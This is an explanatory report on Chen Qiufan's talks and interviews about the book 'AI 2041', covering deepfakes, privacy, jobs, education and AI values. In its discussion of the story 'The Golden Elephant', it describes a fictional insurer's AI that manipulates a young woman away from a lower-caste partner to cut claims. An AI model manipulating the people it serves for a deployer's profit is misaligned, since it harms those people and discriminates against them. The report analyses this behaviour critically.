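# Chen Qiufan's talks and interviews on "AI 2041"

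## The book and the writer who promoted it

Chen Qiufan (陈楸帆, also known in English as Stanley Chan) is a Chinese science-fiction writer. In September 2021 he published *AI 2041: Ten Visions for Our Future* with Kai-Fu Lee, a computer scientist and AI investor who had earlier run Google's business in China. The book pairs ten short stories by Chen, all set in 2041, with ten essays by Lee explaining the technology. Chen has since discussed the book at conferences and in podcasts, interviews and essays, mostly in English. He usually talks about how AI will affect work, privacy, schooling and trust in what people see.

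Chen grew up in Shantou, on the coast of Guangdong province, and published his first story in 1997, at sixteen. He told Jordyn Haime (2022), in *Chen Qiufan on Science Fiction as a Weapon of Storytelling*, that the story is about aliens who, instead of invading, hand out wonderful technology until people cannot live without it and become slaves. Yi-Ling Liu's (2021) *Wired* profile, *Sci-Fi Writer or Prophet?*, traces the career that followed. Chen studied Chinese literature and film at Peking University, worked briefly and unhappily in real estate, then worked in advertising at the search company Baidu and in marketing at Google. He returned to Baidu in 2013, moved to a virtual-reality start-up two years later, and quit in 2017 to write full-time. So he knows the technology industry well, but from the marketing side. By 2025 he was also an assistant professor at Hong Kong Metropolitan University.

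Chen is best known for *Waste Tide*, a 2013 novel that came out in English in 2019. In it, migrant workers rise up on Silicon Isle, a dump for the world's discarded electronics. The island is modeled on a real place, Guiyu, which is about an hour's drive from Shantou, as Chen told Gautam Bhatia of the magazine *Strange Horizons*. Before writing the novel, he spent time there watching people sort the waste.

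Chen calls this kind of work science fiction realism, which describes present social reality through near-future technology. He promoted the phrase at an awards forum in 2012 but did not invent it. In *從科幻現實到現實科幻* (roughly, "From science-fiction realism to realistic science fiction"), Chen (2022) credits the older writer Zheng Wenguang, who argued in 1981 that science fiction reflects real life like a refracting mirror rather than a flat one.

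The year he left his last technology job, Chen also started writing with an AI program. He was working on a collection about people and AI, *The Algorithms for Life*, and wondered why an AI should not be one of its authors. He told Jane McConnell, host of the podcast *Imaginize World*, that he went to an engineer friend at the AI institute of Sinovation Ventures, Lee's investment firm. They used open-source code to train a small model on Chen's writing. It combined a convolutional neural network, which picks up short local patterns, with a long short-term memory network, which reads text in order and keeps a memory of what came before. Chen typed in keywords and a subject, and the program returned passages of a few dozen to about a hundred characters, some of them nonsense. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, also produce text by continuing their input, but they are trained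 on far more text.

In *Sci-fi writer experiments with the effects of AI*, an interview with the Shanghai news site SHINE, Chen said the AI program could not hold a plot together, so he imagined a story around its fragments. The program supplied about a tenth of that story, "The State of Trance". Another team's AI program, built to judge fiction, then ranked it first against thousands of others from Chinese literary magazines, ahead of one by the Nobel laureate Mo Yan.

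Chen tells this anecdote often, and it is a good one. It is weak evidence that machines could write well in 2017, though. By his account, the judging program drew a curve for each story and scored the balance of its structure, and structure was the part the writing program could not do. (SHINE dates the experiment to 2018, perhaps because the ranking covered that year's stories. Chen himself says 2017.)

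### How Chen and Lee made the book

Chen and Lee had known each other slightly at Google. Lee told Yi-Ling Liu that computer scientists and science-fiction writers do not speak the same language, and that he needed a partner who understood the technology and could tell a story. Chen said at the TechCrunch Disrupt conference in September 2021 that he had long wanted to write about future technology based on specific science and theory, but that he was not an expert and could not do it alone.

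Lee described the plan at the same event, according to *AI luminary Kai-Fu Lee and sci-fi author Chen Qiufan predict the future*, Utile News Today's repost of TechCrunch's article. He wanted to fit about fifteen technologies into ten stories and order them from easy to hard, so that the book would work as a kind of AI textbook. Both men wanted the stories spread across different industries, such as education and healthcare. Setting the stories in ten countries was Chen's idea. Lee's essay after each story explains the technology and why it might lead to the future Chen describes.

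In a summary of *AI 2041* for the Next Big Idea Club, Lee presented the book as a new genre, "scientific fiction", meaning that the stories use only technology he and Chen thought plausible within twenty years. Chen gave his fullest explanation of how they judged plausibility to Qu and Liu (2023), in *Sci-Fi Luminary Chen Qiufan on AI and Chinese Literature Abroad*. They started from Moore's law, the observation that computer chips grow more powerful at a steady exponential rate, looked for fields where new ideas and resources were gathering, and imagined how hardware would improve. He called the results rational, linear projections, and conceded that AI had since advanced faster than they predicted.

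His accounts of the research are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 interview he said the idea came in 2019, and that he and Lee then spent about six months studying what experts in law, philosophy, the social sciences and other fields were saying about AI's future before settling on ten stories. In a July 2021 TED talk, however, Chen (2021) described almost two years of visits to laboratories, AI scientists, entrepreneurs and scholars to draw up a realistic road map for the technology.

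The two accounts probably describe overlapping work. The six months came before the outline and focused more on AI's effects on society, while the visits were about the technology itself. Two years from 2019 would end shortly before the TED talk, so the two-year figure likely covers most of the project, perhaps including the writing. Chen named no laboratory or interviewee in either account, so it is hard to judge how systematic the work was.

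Chen told Yi-Ling Liu that he leaned towards darker endings and Lee towards positive ones. He said Lee thought of a narrative as a sequence of steps, like a manual, while he himself preferred ambiguity. They agreed to make the book mostly hopeful, largely to counter the hostile machines in the films they had grown up with.

Zhejiang People's Publishing House published the Chinese edition, *AI未来进行式*, in 2022. In *人工智能时代的科幻创作* ("Science fiction writing in the age of AI"), Chen (2025) describes the book to Chinese readers as half science-fiction narrative and half technical white paper. Penguin Random House Canada's *AI 2041* page lists a March 2024 English reissue with a new foreword by Lee.

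### The stories Chen returns to

Six of the ten stories come up again and again in Chen's talks and interviews.

"The Golden Elephant" takes place in Mumbai. An insurance company's AI nudges its customers towards healthier lives, and also works to keep a young woman away from Sahej, the boy she loves, whose family belongs to a caste once treated as untouchable. The story illustrates what AI researchers call alignment, which means making an AI system act on the values or intentions that people want it to have. The system serves the insurer's intentions quite well, but doesn't take the young woman's into account.

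In "Gods Behind the Masks", a skilled maker of deepfakes in Lagos accepts a commission to recreate a long-dead celebrity on video and begins to suspect his client's motives. A deepfake is video, sound or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The maker's video has to fool human viewers, the video site's automatic scanners and the government's facial recognition.

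The technique behind the story is the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks that train against each other. The first, the generator, turns random numbers into an image. The second, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real photographs and the generator's fakes, and gives each one a probability of being real. The training procedure then adjusts both networks. It changes the discriminator so that it makes fewer mistakes, and the generator so that its fakes earn higher probabilities. In the standard notation, training pushes the discriminator D to raise, and the generator G to lower, the quantity

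E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

where x is a real image, z is the random input and E stands for the average over many examples. Over many rounds the fakes improve because the detector improves. In the ideal end state the discriminator gives every image a probability of one half, which is to say it is guessing.

Policing deepfakes with software is difficult because a good detector can also be used to train a better generator. Shen Chunhua, a computer-vision researcher at Zhejiang University, was more confident about detection at a Tencent Cloud event in May 2022. According to SegmentFault (2022), Shen said that even when the eye sees no difference, generated images still differ statistically from real ones, and algorithms can detect the difference. Chen's plot about a forger depends on fakes sometimes fooling the eye and algorithms sometimes detecting them.

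"Twin Sparrows" is about children who grow up with AI companions that adapt to how each child learns, and about schooling that can turn into pure competition. Lee and Chen draw different lessons from it. Lee said at the Tencent event that AI could not replace human teachers and should assist them. Chen, who blames his own schooling for teaching him mainly to compete, told McConnell that there may be no need for teachers, schools or classes in the future.

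Chen opened the TED talk with a story that is clearly the plot of "Contactless Love". COVID is still circulating in 2041, and the main character, who has not left home for three years, learns that a lover from an online game has flown in and is in quarantine with a dangerous new variant. To reach the hospital, the frightened main character has to cross a city full of robots, with an app that buzzes when a possible carrier comes near and a film on the wrist that displays vaccination records.

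"The Job Savior" is set in San Francisco. Computer History Museum's *AI 2041* (2021) describes the story's new "job reallocation" industry, which serves workers whom AI has displaced. Some of them end up with paid, eight-to-five work that AI has designed and that produces nothing real. Chen does not think the obvious alternative, a universal basic income paid regularly to everyone whether or not they work, would be enough on its own.

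In "The Isle of Happiness", a Russian joins a gathering of the very rich in Qatar, where AI is supposed to work out what would make each of them happy. This requires a lot of personal data. To protect privacy, Chen proposes "middleware", a service that sits between people and the technology platforms. He told Haime that it would let people use their data across many platforms without giving all of it to any one of them.

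### Where Chen has spoken about the book

The main appearances and texts from 2021 onwards, with what survives of each:

- March 2021, English: Yi-Ling Liu's profile in *Wired*, six months before publication. Full article, with quotations from Chen.
- July 2021, English: the TED talk. Full transcript, and an audio release of 8 September, iono.fm's *A sci-fi vision of life in 2041* (2021).
- September 2021, English: TechCrunch Disrupt, with Lee. A write-up with edited quotations.
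- 29 September 2021, English: a session with Lee for a business magazine, Fast Company's *AI in 2041* (2021). A programme listing only.
- Around the launch, English: a conversation with Lee for TED members. Recording.
- About January 2022, English: the SHINE interview in Shanghai. Article with quotations.
- 6 February 2022, English: Haime's interview for *The Wire China*. Full text.
- Undated, English: an online panel with three scholars of Chinese literature and science fiction at a London university, SOAS's *AI 2041*. Recording.
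- December 2022, Chinese: the essay on science fiction realism, in a Hong Kong journal. Full text.
- 11 November 2023, English: a panel at the Paris Peace Forum, a conference on global governance. Short quotations in Qu and Liu's article.
- November 2023, English: two interviews during a European book tour, with Qu and Liu and with McConnell. Full text of the first, full transcript of the second.
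- 2025, Chinese: the article on writing in the age of AI, in a science-writing journal. Full text.
- 6 July 2025, English: *Sci-fi and soul?* (2025), a 29-minute interview, apparently for the Russian state broadcaster RT. Recording.

Searches found nothing from 2026 and no Chinese-language launch event in 2022 with Chen on stage. The best-documented launch event, the Tencent Cloud discussion of 8 May, had Lee as its star guest, and Chen was not among the named speakers. Lee told the audience of engineers that he wanted to explain AI to people who knew nothing about it and to give technical people, who he thought lacked imagination about its uses, new scenarios to think about.

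Chen's 2022 essay in Chinese does not discuss *AI 2041*, and his 2025 article gives it about a paragraph. Most of what he told Chinese readers when the book first reached them is missing from the record. It would be a mistake to fill this gap from the English interviews, because Chen told Yi-Ling Liu that he changes his pitch with the listener. When he speaks to the government, he said, he presents science fiction as a tool for innovation.

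## The launch talks of 2021 and early 2022: hopeful fiction, deepfakes and data

Chen spent much of the book's launch explaining why people should learn about AI from short stories. He made roughly the same case at TED in July 2021, at TechCrunch Disrupt that September and in his *Wire China* interview in February 2022.

### The case for hopeful fiction

The argument begins with films. Chen told Haime that AI and robots on screen had always looked dystopian, as in *Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and that this gave the mass audience a "false narrative". (He has nothing against the films as films. A sidebar to the interview lists *2001* as his favorite.)

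Chen thinks false pictures matter because people build what they have imagined. He told the TED audience that many scientists would admit to taking inspiration from fiction, and he mentioned the modern submarine, the laser gun, the mobile phone and CRISPR, a tool for editing genes. He told Haime that science fiction had also driven him into technology, and that when he was young he dreamed of working for a company like Google.

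Chen thought writers should offer futures that readers would want and could plausibly bring about. He hoped the book would draw young people into AI research, because he thought technology was the only valid tool people had against problems such as climate change and the pandemic. Lee likewise said on Tools and Weapons, the podcast of Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that science fiction could inspire the people who work on AI. At TechCrunch Disrupt, Chen said that fiction already had enough AI monsters, and that people owed it to themselves and their children to imagine a future they wanted. This is only the gist of his remarks, because the source, All Global News's rewrite of TechCrunch's article, rephrases the quotations.

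On stage, Chen said AI *could* improve people's lives, but he asked whether it would really solve problems like unemployment and isolation, and left the question open. TED's podcast blurb overstated this as a belief that AI will make everyone's life better, healthier and safer.

Hope is a slightly odd fit for science fiction realism, which is about the present, including its faults. At TED, Chen nevertheless described the book as a blend of science fiction realism and analysis of technology, and said that it tried to portray a future in which AI could do good. His 2022 essay, *從科幻現實到現實科幻*, offers a way to connect hope and realism. He writes that Chinese science fiction should move from reflecting reality to thinking about it, and perhaps eventually to intervening in it. A hopeful story meant to draw teenagers into research labs is an intervention of this kind.

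His example in the essay is his novel *Waste Tide*. In the decade after he finished it, electronic waste went from a hidden trade to a mainstream concern, and in 2018 China banned imports of foreign waste. Chen doesn't claim that the novel caused any of this, but he reports that readers in Thailand, South Africa, India and the United States wrote to him about it. Some said they understood their own situation better or felt for strangers on the other side of the world, and some had changed how they lived and shopped. Letters to an author are modest evidence, but they suggest that a novel can change people. They also complicate the case for hopeful fiction, because *Waste Tide* is grim.

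The list of inventions is weaker evidence. At most it shows that stories influence engineers, not that writers are good at predicting what engineers will build. Nobody keeps a matching list of fictional machines that were never built. CRISPR is also a strange item to include, because biologists adapted it from a defense that bacteria use against viruses. In his own history of the genre, Chen describes research influencing fiction too, crediting the "golden age" of American science fiction in the 1940s and 1950s partly to the national research effort in rockets, atomic energy and space.

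A bigger problem with treating the stories as forecasts is that Chen and Lee chose their tone for its effect on readers. Hernandez's critical review, *The Digital Age of Enlightenment*, quotes Chen's statement in the book that "we imagine a future we would like to live in, and shape." Lee had a further motive, according to *Twenty Years From Now* (Parsons, 2021), because he believes that too much negativity about AI could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. An author who believes that has a reason to play down bad outcomes even when they are likely.

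Lee said at TechCrunch Disrupt that he expected about 80% of his predictions to be roughly right. He made them by projecting trends in computing power, data and quality. That method might predict how convincing a deepfake will look in 2041, but it is not much help in predicting whether people will use deepfakes decently, and the hope in the book depends on questions like that one. The stories hold up better as sketches of what a tolerable future might require, since for that purpose they only have to be possible, not likely.

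"Quantum Genocide", the book's story about autonomous weapons, is deliberately bleak. Lee wanted it to unsettle readers because he considers such weapons the greatest existential threat from AI. Chen told Haime that people had called the book bright and optimistic, but also the darkest thing they had ever read.

In November 2023 Chen suggested that fear of AI could be useful. He told McConnell on Imaginize World that humanity might need AI as an "external crisis", perhaps not even a real one, to make it act as a single species. That comes very close to defending *Terminator*. It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint about false narratives. AI researchers still disagree about how false the picture of hostile machines is.

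Chen ended the TED talk by saying that people must first learn to imagine any future they want to create. When McConnell asked him about this, he said imagination draws on bodily experience, childhood memory, family history and dreams, and is not driven by logic. He and Lee had worked out the book's technology in nearly the opposite way, by extending trends in hardware. His account of imagination describes well how someone might write the fiction, but it gives no reason to trust the forecast.

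### Deepfakes and the revived dead

"Gods Behind the Masks" pits a forger in Lagos against several kinds of detector. Utile News Today describes him as knowledgeable about GANs, image inspection and how media spread. He needs all of this knowledge because people and machines check his video for different things. Viewers notice whether the celebrity looks and sounds right. A video site's scanner can check for statistical traces of the software that made the images, while facial recognition compares the face with stored faces. Even a perfect likeness may carry traces of the software, and removing them may spoil the likeness.

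In the story, scanners and facial recognition are routine, yet a client with a suspicious motive is still willing to pay for a forgery. At TED, Chen described a very different 2041. He listed things that "could happen" by then: anti-fake detectors would be standard in cybersecurity, and the abuse of deepfakes to spread rumors and hatred would be "a thing of the past". The talk lasted only eight minutes, and he didn't explain how the detectors would defeat deepfakes. His own story gives good reason to doubt that they would.

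In *2041 envisioned*, an interview with the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, before the book came out, Lee called deepfake detection an arms race that depends on computing power. He wanted every website to scan for deepfakes the way computers scan for viruses, but said some would still get through and people would need to get used to it. The comparison is apt, because computers still get viruses after decades of standard antivirus software.

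Even a very good detector would struggle on a large video site. Suppose, with invented figures, that people upload 10 million videos a day and one in a thousand is a malicious fake. A detector that catches 99% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine videos would catch 9,900 fakes and miss 100. It would also flag 99,900 genuine videos, about ten for every fake it catches. Making the detector less sensitive would reduce the false alarms but let more fakes through.

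Lee also mentioned authenticating video at the moment of capture. One way is for the camera to attach a digital signature computed from the recording, so that the signature no longer matches if anyone alters the file. Lee thought upgrading every camera and phone would take twenty years, until around 2041. Authentication at capture seems a better basis for Chen's forecast than detectors. But it would only verify signed footage, and for years much genuine video would have no signature.

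In December 2026, about five years after the TED talk, the abuse was still serious enough for new laws. The European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that an EU ban on "nudification" apps had begun to apply that month. These apps use AI to make fake nude images of real people. The ban also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

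Chen's forecast leaves out nudification. A fake nude can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake, so a detector that labels it correctly does little for the victim. Going after nudification apps makes more sense. Chen was thinking of lies that people believe, and better detection would at least help with those. His forecast still has fifteen years to run, and a ban doesn't show how well detectors work.

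He returned to the subject in June 2023 on the Infinite Loops podcast. The topic list for the episode, *Chen Qiufan — AI 2041* (2023), included "Deep fakes & narrative collapse". That sounds much gloomier than the TED talk, though it is a heading and may be the host's phrase. When McConnell asked him that November how people could widen their limited view of the world, he blamed recommendation algorithms that feed people what they already like. He also said that a small change of wording can shift how an event looks, but he did not mention forgeries.

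Chen liked a project by Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, that uses machine learning to let readers compare coverage of the same story from across the political spectrum. This might help with slanted reporting, but it would not catch a fake video that outlets on every side had taken for real.

Chen was cheerful about another use of similar technology, telling TED that by 2041 Kobe Bryant, Diego Maradona and Whitney Houston could return as "immortal virtual characters" in personalized entertainment. The Lagos forger also recreates a dead celebrity. The important differences are whether the audience knows and whether the dead person or their family agreed, but Chen mentioned neither. Bryant and Maradona had died less than two years before the talk. Dai Xin, one of the experts in the Berggruen Institute's *Imaginaries of Immortality in the Age of AI*, warned that a "digital immortality" industry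 could digitally resurrect people without their consent.

In Chen's story "My Haunting Idol", a young woman summons the ghost of her favorite pop star to help solve his murder. Hernandez says the star was only ever a virtual character on a server. If so, the plot avoids the hardest part of the question, because the star has no family to object.

McConnell brought the story up in 2023 to ask whether AI could touch people's hearts. Chen was no longer sure that it couldn't. He described a Chinese project in which, he said, AI therapists had done better than human ones with depressed and suicidal patients. If AI can affect people that deeply, a revived star could strongly influence a grieving fan, which makes consent even more important.

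### Privacy and the power of the state

Personalized entertainment, like most of the services in the book, needs personal data. When Haime asked how China had become so advanced in AI, Chen first mentioned data, which is collected on a massive scale from a huge population. Earlier in the interview he had said that AI spread so widely in China because there were few rules on the collection and use of private data. He called this risky for ordinary people, who don't know how others will use the data they give away. China's advantage and its privacy problem therefore both come largely from mass data collection under few rules, though Chen did not make this connection.

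Asked how people could keep their privacy, Chen first named federated learning. He credited the idea to Lee, although researchers at Google introduced it in 2016. Suppose several hospitals want to train one model to recognize a disease. A central server sends each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy on its own patients' records and sends back only the model's adjusted internal numbers, or weights. The server then averages them, counting hospitals with more records more heavily:

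w = Σ (nₖ / n) wₖ

Here wₖ stands for the weights from hospital k, nₖ for its number of records and n for the total. The server sends out the new average and the process repeats. The records never leave the hospitals, but an attacker can sometimes work out parts of them from the weights.

His other answer was middleware, the go-between service from "The Isle of Happiness". He compared it to Web3, a loose name for services that use blockchains to give people control of their own data. He admitted that the technology, infrastructure, policy and public understanding were not ready, but thought they could all develop within two decades.

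These answer a question about companies, but they help much less against a government that can order a hospital or a middleware provider to hand over the data it holds. They also don't settle whether people agreed to the use of their data, a question Chen later raised about scientific data in a podcast for the International Science Council.

Chen thought China's rules from the previous year on technology companies and data were right for now, and said the country was catching up with Europe, which already had the GDPR, its data-protection law. He had friends in policymaking and trusted them not to let the rules slow innovation too much. He also wanted anthropologists, sociologists and psychologists to join the discussion, as at the Macy conferences, the mid-century meetings where researchers from many fields helped create cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

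Haime then asked whether top-down rules would be effective. Chen did not quite answer that, and instead talked about experiments in AI governance, some of them in the countryside, which had come up at a conference that the UN and Tsinghua University hosted in December 2021. He expected China to combine national rules with local ones, and to lead the world in doing so.

In the hardest question, Haime said that the government in Xinjiang had used its most advanced technology to track and detain Uyghur Muslims, and asked what anyone could do about governments that have the power to regulate AI but use data for their own benefit. Chen replied that the whole world had the same problem. He said that emergencies push people to give up their rights to the state, and that he saw no alternative during the pandemic. He added that governments were centralizing and gaining control over private data through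 systems that track behavior. He expected this to speed up and end in war, extremism and the doom of civilization unless people invented an alternative to capitalism and modern government.

He neither disputed what Haime said about Xinjiang nor mentioned Xinjiang, the Uyghurs or the Chinese government. Caution is an obvious possible reason for a writer living in Shanghai, though he gave no reason himself. His comments on state power were blunt and far darker than anything in the TED talk. But they don't work as an answer about Xinjiang, because the mass detentions began years before the pandemic and the Uyghurs did not trade their rights for safety in an emergency.

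His answer fits the story he had told at TED seven months earlier, in which the main character needs the wrist film to use transport and so to reach the hospital. In the talk, though, the film and the virus-warning app were mostly helpful gadgets in a love story. Chen did not ask who kept the data or whether anyone would switch the system off once the danger had passed.

He was vague again when Haime asked whether Western countries should cooperate more with China on technology or take a harder line on its abuses. He said that climate change was more urgent, that refusing to cooperate was not smart, and that people should think as one species, but he did not address the abuses.

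At TechCrunch Disrupt, Chen had been more willing to talk about powerful countries. All Global News reported that he had set the stories in ten countries because AI should serve everyone, not only the "AI superpowers", Lee's term for the leading nations. He feared that the alternative was a future of autonomous weapons in which those superpowers controlled developing countries and vulnerable people. Lee told ITU that inequality between countries was already growing, and suggested that poorer countries put their resources into their most gifted students. Chen offered no comparable plan. He told Haime that China would definitely lead on AI governance, but China is one of the superpowers he was worried about, and he did not say who would hold it to his principle that AI should serve everyone.

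## After ChatGPT: jobs, inequality and whose values AI should follow, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, fourteen months after *AI 2041* came out in English. When Chen toured Europe with the book a year later, he told Qu and Liu that AI was moving surprisingly fast compared with the book's "rational, linear projections", and that its stories could come true in less than two decades.

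ChatGPT also led Chen to pause his next novel, a *Waste Tide* sequel set on an artificial island that looks like a hopeful answer to climate change but depends on people nobody sees. He told McConnell that he didn't want readers to think ChatGPT could do a better job than his AI character. He was considering explaining less of the technology and writing something closer to myth, nearly the opposite of how he and Lee had planned *AI 2041*.

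"Linear" is imprecise for projections that started from Moore's law, which is exponential. Chen presumably meant that he and Lee had extended existing trends without allowing for a sudden jump. His stories are mostly about families, schools and jobs. These tend to change more slowly than software, so the stories may have aged better than the technology in them.

Chen kept returning to the problem of reality catching up with fiction. re:publica's *#rp25 speaker Chen Qiufan* (2025) announced his talk at the Berlin digital-society conference, "Is Reality Outpacing Fiction?" In September 2026 his novel *Ocean Break* won a Galaxy Award, a major Chinese science-fiction prize. He told the *Global Times* reporter Li (2026), in *Interview with Chinese sci-fi writer*, that ChatGPT had spread around the world while he was writing the novel, and that real technology had caught up with some of its details.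 *Ocean Break* may be the novel he had paused, though Li does not make the connection.

### Lost jobs and lost purpose

Chen's main story about work is "The Job Savior", in which displaced workers get paid to do simulated jobs. He told McConnell that some readers find this future bleak, while others want it because people get paid without doing anything real. He thought something like it would definitely happen. To him, it goes only a little further than what the anthropologist David Graeber called "bullshit jobs", which are so pointless that even the people doing them cannot justify them. Chen said these jobs were already everywhere, but gave no figures.

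He also mentioned the idea that perhaps 20% of a country's population could produce enough for everyone. A universal basic income could then support the rest, but Chen said it would not solve the whole problem because people also need purpose and dignity. The subject had come up that June on Infinite Loops, whose topic list included "Do we need real jobs?"

Graeber's views fit poorly with this scheme. In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018) he argued that pointless work makes people miserable, and he favored a basic income partly because it would let them quit. If he was right, the simulated jobs would harm the workers they were supposed to help, at least once the workers found out the jobs were simulated. If they never found out, their dignity would depend on a deception. Chen wasn't really recommending the scheme, and agreed with McConnell that it was sad.

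*Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (Scripter, 2026) describes a common reply to worries about AI and meaning, which is that people can get what they value in work from other activities, often better ones. Chen's account of purpose fits this reply. He told McConnell about Abraham Maslow's pyramid of human needs, with food and safety at the bottom, and said that Maslow had later added a spiritual level at the top. (Chen dated this to the 1980s, but Maslow died in 1970.) Chen said people have to build up from the bottom. A basic income would help people meet the needs at the bottom, and nothing he said about the spiritual level requires a job.

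Xinmin Weekly (2026), a Shanghai magazine, reported that companies were quietly hiring less rather than simply laying people off. Hiring for junior posts had fallen by 7.7% at companies that adopted AI, and by as much as 40% in industries such as wholesale and retail, according to the magazine. It also cited a LinkedIn report that AI had created at least 1.3 million jobs in two years, more than it had replaced, though the new jobs were far more demanding than the junior posts that had disappeared. "The Job Savior" is about workers who lose their jobs, but on this account the more typical victims so far may be people who can't get a first job.

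Chen's evidence for a loss of purpose comes mainly from his visits to schools and universities. He told McConnell that when he asks students what they really love to do, he gets blank faces. He connected this with "involution", the anthropologist Xiang Biao's popularized term for exhausting competition that gets people nowhere, and with "lying flat", which means giving up on work, marriage and buying things. Blank faces are weak evidence, since teenagers may not want to tell a visiting author what they love. Even if Chen read them correctly, most of these students had no career to lose yet, and he blamed competition rather than AI, so saving jobs would not solve the problem.

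Having work does not guarantee a sense of purpose either. Xinmin Weekly described people who use AI tools to run one-person companies while traveling. The scholar Xu Jilin told the magazine that they had gained the sky but lost the earth by leaving the system.

### Who sets the algorithm's goals

When McConnell asked whether AI could make insurance better, Chen said it could analyze data and make decisions more capably than people. But insurers would still want to maximize profit and avoid risk. In "The Golden Elephant", this shapes the AI's objective function, the quantity that a system tries to make as large as possible. One way to write the insurer's version is that the AI chooses whichever nudge *a* gives the highest value of

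E[premiums − claims | a] + λ · E[customer's welfare | a]

where E is the average result the system expects and λ is the weight on the customer's welfare. Chen's point was that the insurer sets the weights, and adjusts them until the system is profitable. If λ is zero, the AI still encourages the young woman to eat well, because healthy customers claim less. It may keep her away from Sahej for the same reason.

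The insurer's AI can discriminate by caste without being programmed to do so. If people in Sahej's neighborhood are poorer, see doctors later and make larger claims, an AI with data on addresses, surnames and spending can find that pattern and treat a romance with him as a health risk. Deleting caste from the data would not help much, because addresses reveal a lot of the same information. Past prejudice helped make the neighborhood poor, and now the insurer profits by avoiding the people who live there. Chen seems to have called this a new caste system, amplified by AI (the transcript has "cost system").

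He blamed capitalism and told McConnell that he couldn't see technology or "the system" changing it. This explanation is too simple, because caste is far older than capitalism and a state insurer under orders to cut costs would have a similar incentive. Nor would the whole economy have to be replaced, since a law can forbid an insurer to act on certain patterns. Chen's hope in the story is Sahej, who wants to become a "humanistic engineer", able to code but also aware of inequality. But if Sahej worked for the insurer, his employer would still choose λ.

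The echo chambers Chen complained about have a similar cause, because a feed that is rewarded for clicks is not rewarded for showing people views they dislike.

Chen also talks about "invisible" people, whose work supports a city but whom most residents never notice. He gave McConnell the example of waste workers, and said a city like Paris wouldn't exist without them. They often lack insurance, healthcare and protection from toxic materials, and the damage builds up over decades.

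Chen's 2025 journal article on writing in the age of AI describes a case closer to the book's subject. In 2024, he writes, the Chinese fiction platform Tomato Novel added a contract clause that let it train AI on authors' work without paying them. Thousands of authors stopped posting new chapters, and the platform then promised to ask for consent and pay reasonably. Chen concludes that authors now produce data as well as stories. The case suggests that he was too gloomy about changing the system. But the authors had leverage because the platform needed their next chapters, and an insurance customer who objects to a profile has much less to withhold.

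### Tutors, therapists and experts

Chen was more hopeful about education. He told McConnell that giving every child the same lessons was unequal, because children differ in talent, interests and ways of learning. He said an AI companion could come to understand a child better than the parents did. He thought the main obstacle was the many people with a stake in the existing school system.

Chen cited no trial showing that AI companions would make schooling more equal. He described Chinese parents buying homes near privileged schools to get the best teachers, and those parents could presumably pay for a better AI companion.

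Motivation could also be a problem. If students have lost interest in everything, as he fears, a patient tutoring program will not help unless it can also get them to use it.

Chen's teaching is more conventional than his forecast. He writes in the journal article that he has run "Deep Writing" workshops at Yale and at universities in Hong Kong since 2023. Students use AI to speed up research and early drafts, which leaves more class time for method and judgments about value. He reports that the workshops markedly improved students' writing, but gives no measurements or comparison group.

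He also named no company or study to support his claim that AI therapists in China had done better than human ones. Some patients may plausibly speak more freely to a machine that won't judge them. But before trusting it with suicidal patients, people would want to know how often it missed an emergency.

In June 2025, during China's college entrance exam season, the news site 环球网 (2025) quoted Chen's prediction that AI models trained on specialist knowledge would surpass the vast majority of experts. He concluded that society would most need people who could connect different fields. It isn't clear why that job would be safer, since large language models train on text from many fields and might be expected to connect them well.

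### Whose values AI should follow

Chen discussed AI alignment on the podcast of the International Science Council's Centre for Science Futures. He said that people in different countries, cultures and languages do not share a single standard, so nobody can teach a machine to follow human values as if they were one thing. He wanted anthropologists and other scholars to contribute as well as engineers, as he did with China's data rules, because AI was supposed to serve people and "the human factor" was missing.

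In November 2023 he told McConnell that humans were "not necessarily aligned to each other", even within the European Union. He had just spoken at the Paris Peace Forum, on a panel that the forum's *Qiufan Chen* page lists as "Navigating the AI Revolution". People from Microsoft, Meta and UNESCO had argued there about regulation, and he thought each was right from their own perspective.

Chen is right that engineering can't settle which values to choose, but neither can anthropology. An anthropologist could describe what people in Mumbai want but would have no special authority to decide whose wishes should count when a young woman and her family disagree. That takes a fair procedure, and Chen did not suggest one. He also said little about the other half of alignment, getting a system to reliably follow a goal that people have agreed on. Nearly everyone would want an AI to refuse to help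 plan a massacre, for example, but it would still be hard to make sure that it always did.

Some of the values Chen wants to add are Buddhist and Daoist. Qu and Liu report that he told the Paris panel that people were one of many kinds of intelligence on the planet and should live in harmony with technology, as in Daoism, where everything is interconnected. He wanted to get beyond the "fear and favor binary". On the science podcast, he said that Buddhism treats sentient species as equals and that he was looking for a way to build such values into machines.

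He had in mind a "whole Earth model" that would learn from animals, plants, fungi and microbes through sensors all over the world. He hoped it would help people feel the suffering of other species. The sensors might be "smart dust", an idea he credited to Stanisław Lem's novel *The Invincible*, in which a swarm of tiny machines wipes people's memories. But data about a fungus does not tell anyone how the fungus feels, if it feels anything. And an AI that treated sentient species as equals would have to object to most livestock farming. Many people would reject that, so the disagreement Chen started from would return.

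Chen practices Daoism, and he doubted that a machine could fully understand it. He said AI could know more about religion than any priest or monk, but it has no body, and some understanding comes only from physical practice. He gave AI the more modest role of a mirror that might help people improve themselves. He had used the same image in August 2023, in *AI provides us a mirror to look into our spiritual mind* (Peltsch, 2023).

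Chen's idea that AI might unite humanity as a common threat, even an unreal one, came partly from an international declaration on AI that governments had just agreed in Britain. Earlier in his conversation with McConnell, he had said that climate change failed to unite people because countries accept that it is harmful but would have to give up part of "my share" to act on it. Limiting AI also means giving something up, and a country that does so may worry about falling behind a rival that doesn't.

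### Plural ethics and "narrative sovereignty"

Chen made a similar argument about values to Chinese readers in an April 2025 essay for 科技日报 (2025), or *Science and Technology Daily*. He wrote that the governance of technology should not be limited to a single value system and should respect the wisdom of different cultures. This time he also had a national purpose, which was for Chinese writers to build a picture of the technological future "with Chinese characteristics", outside Western-dominated AI narratives.

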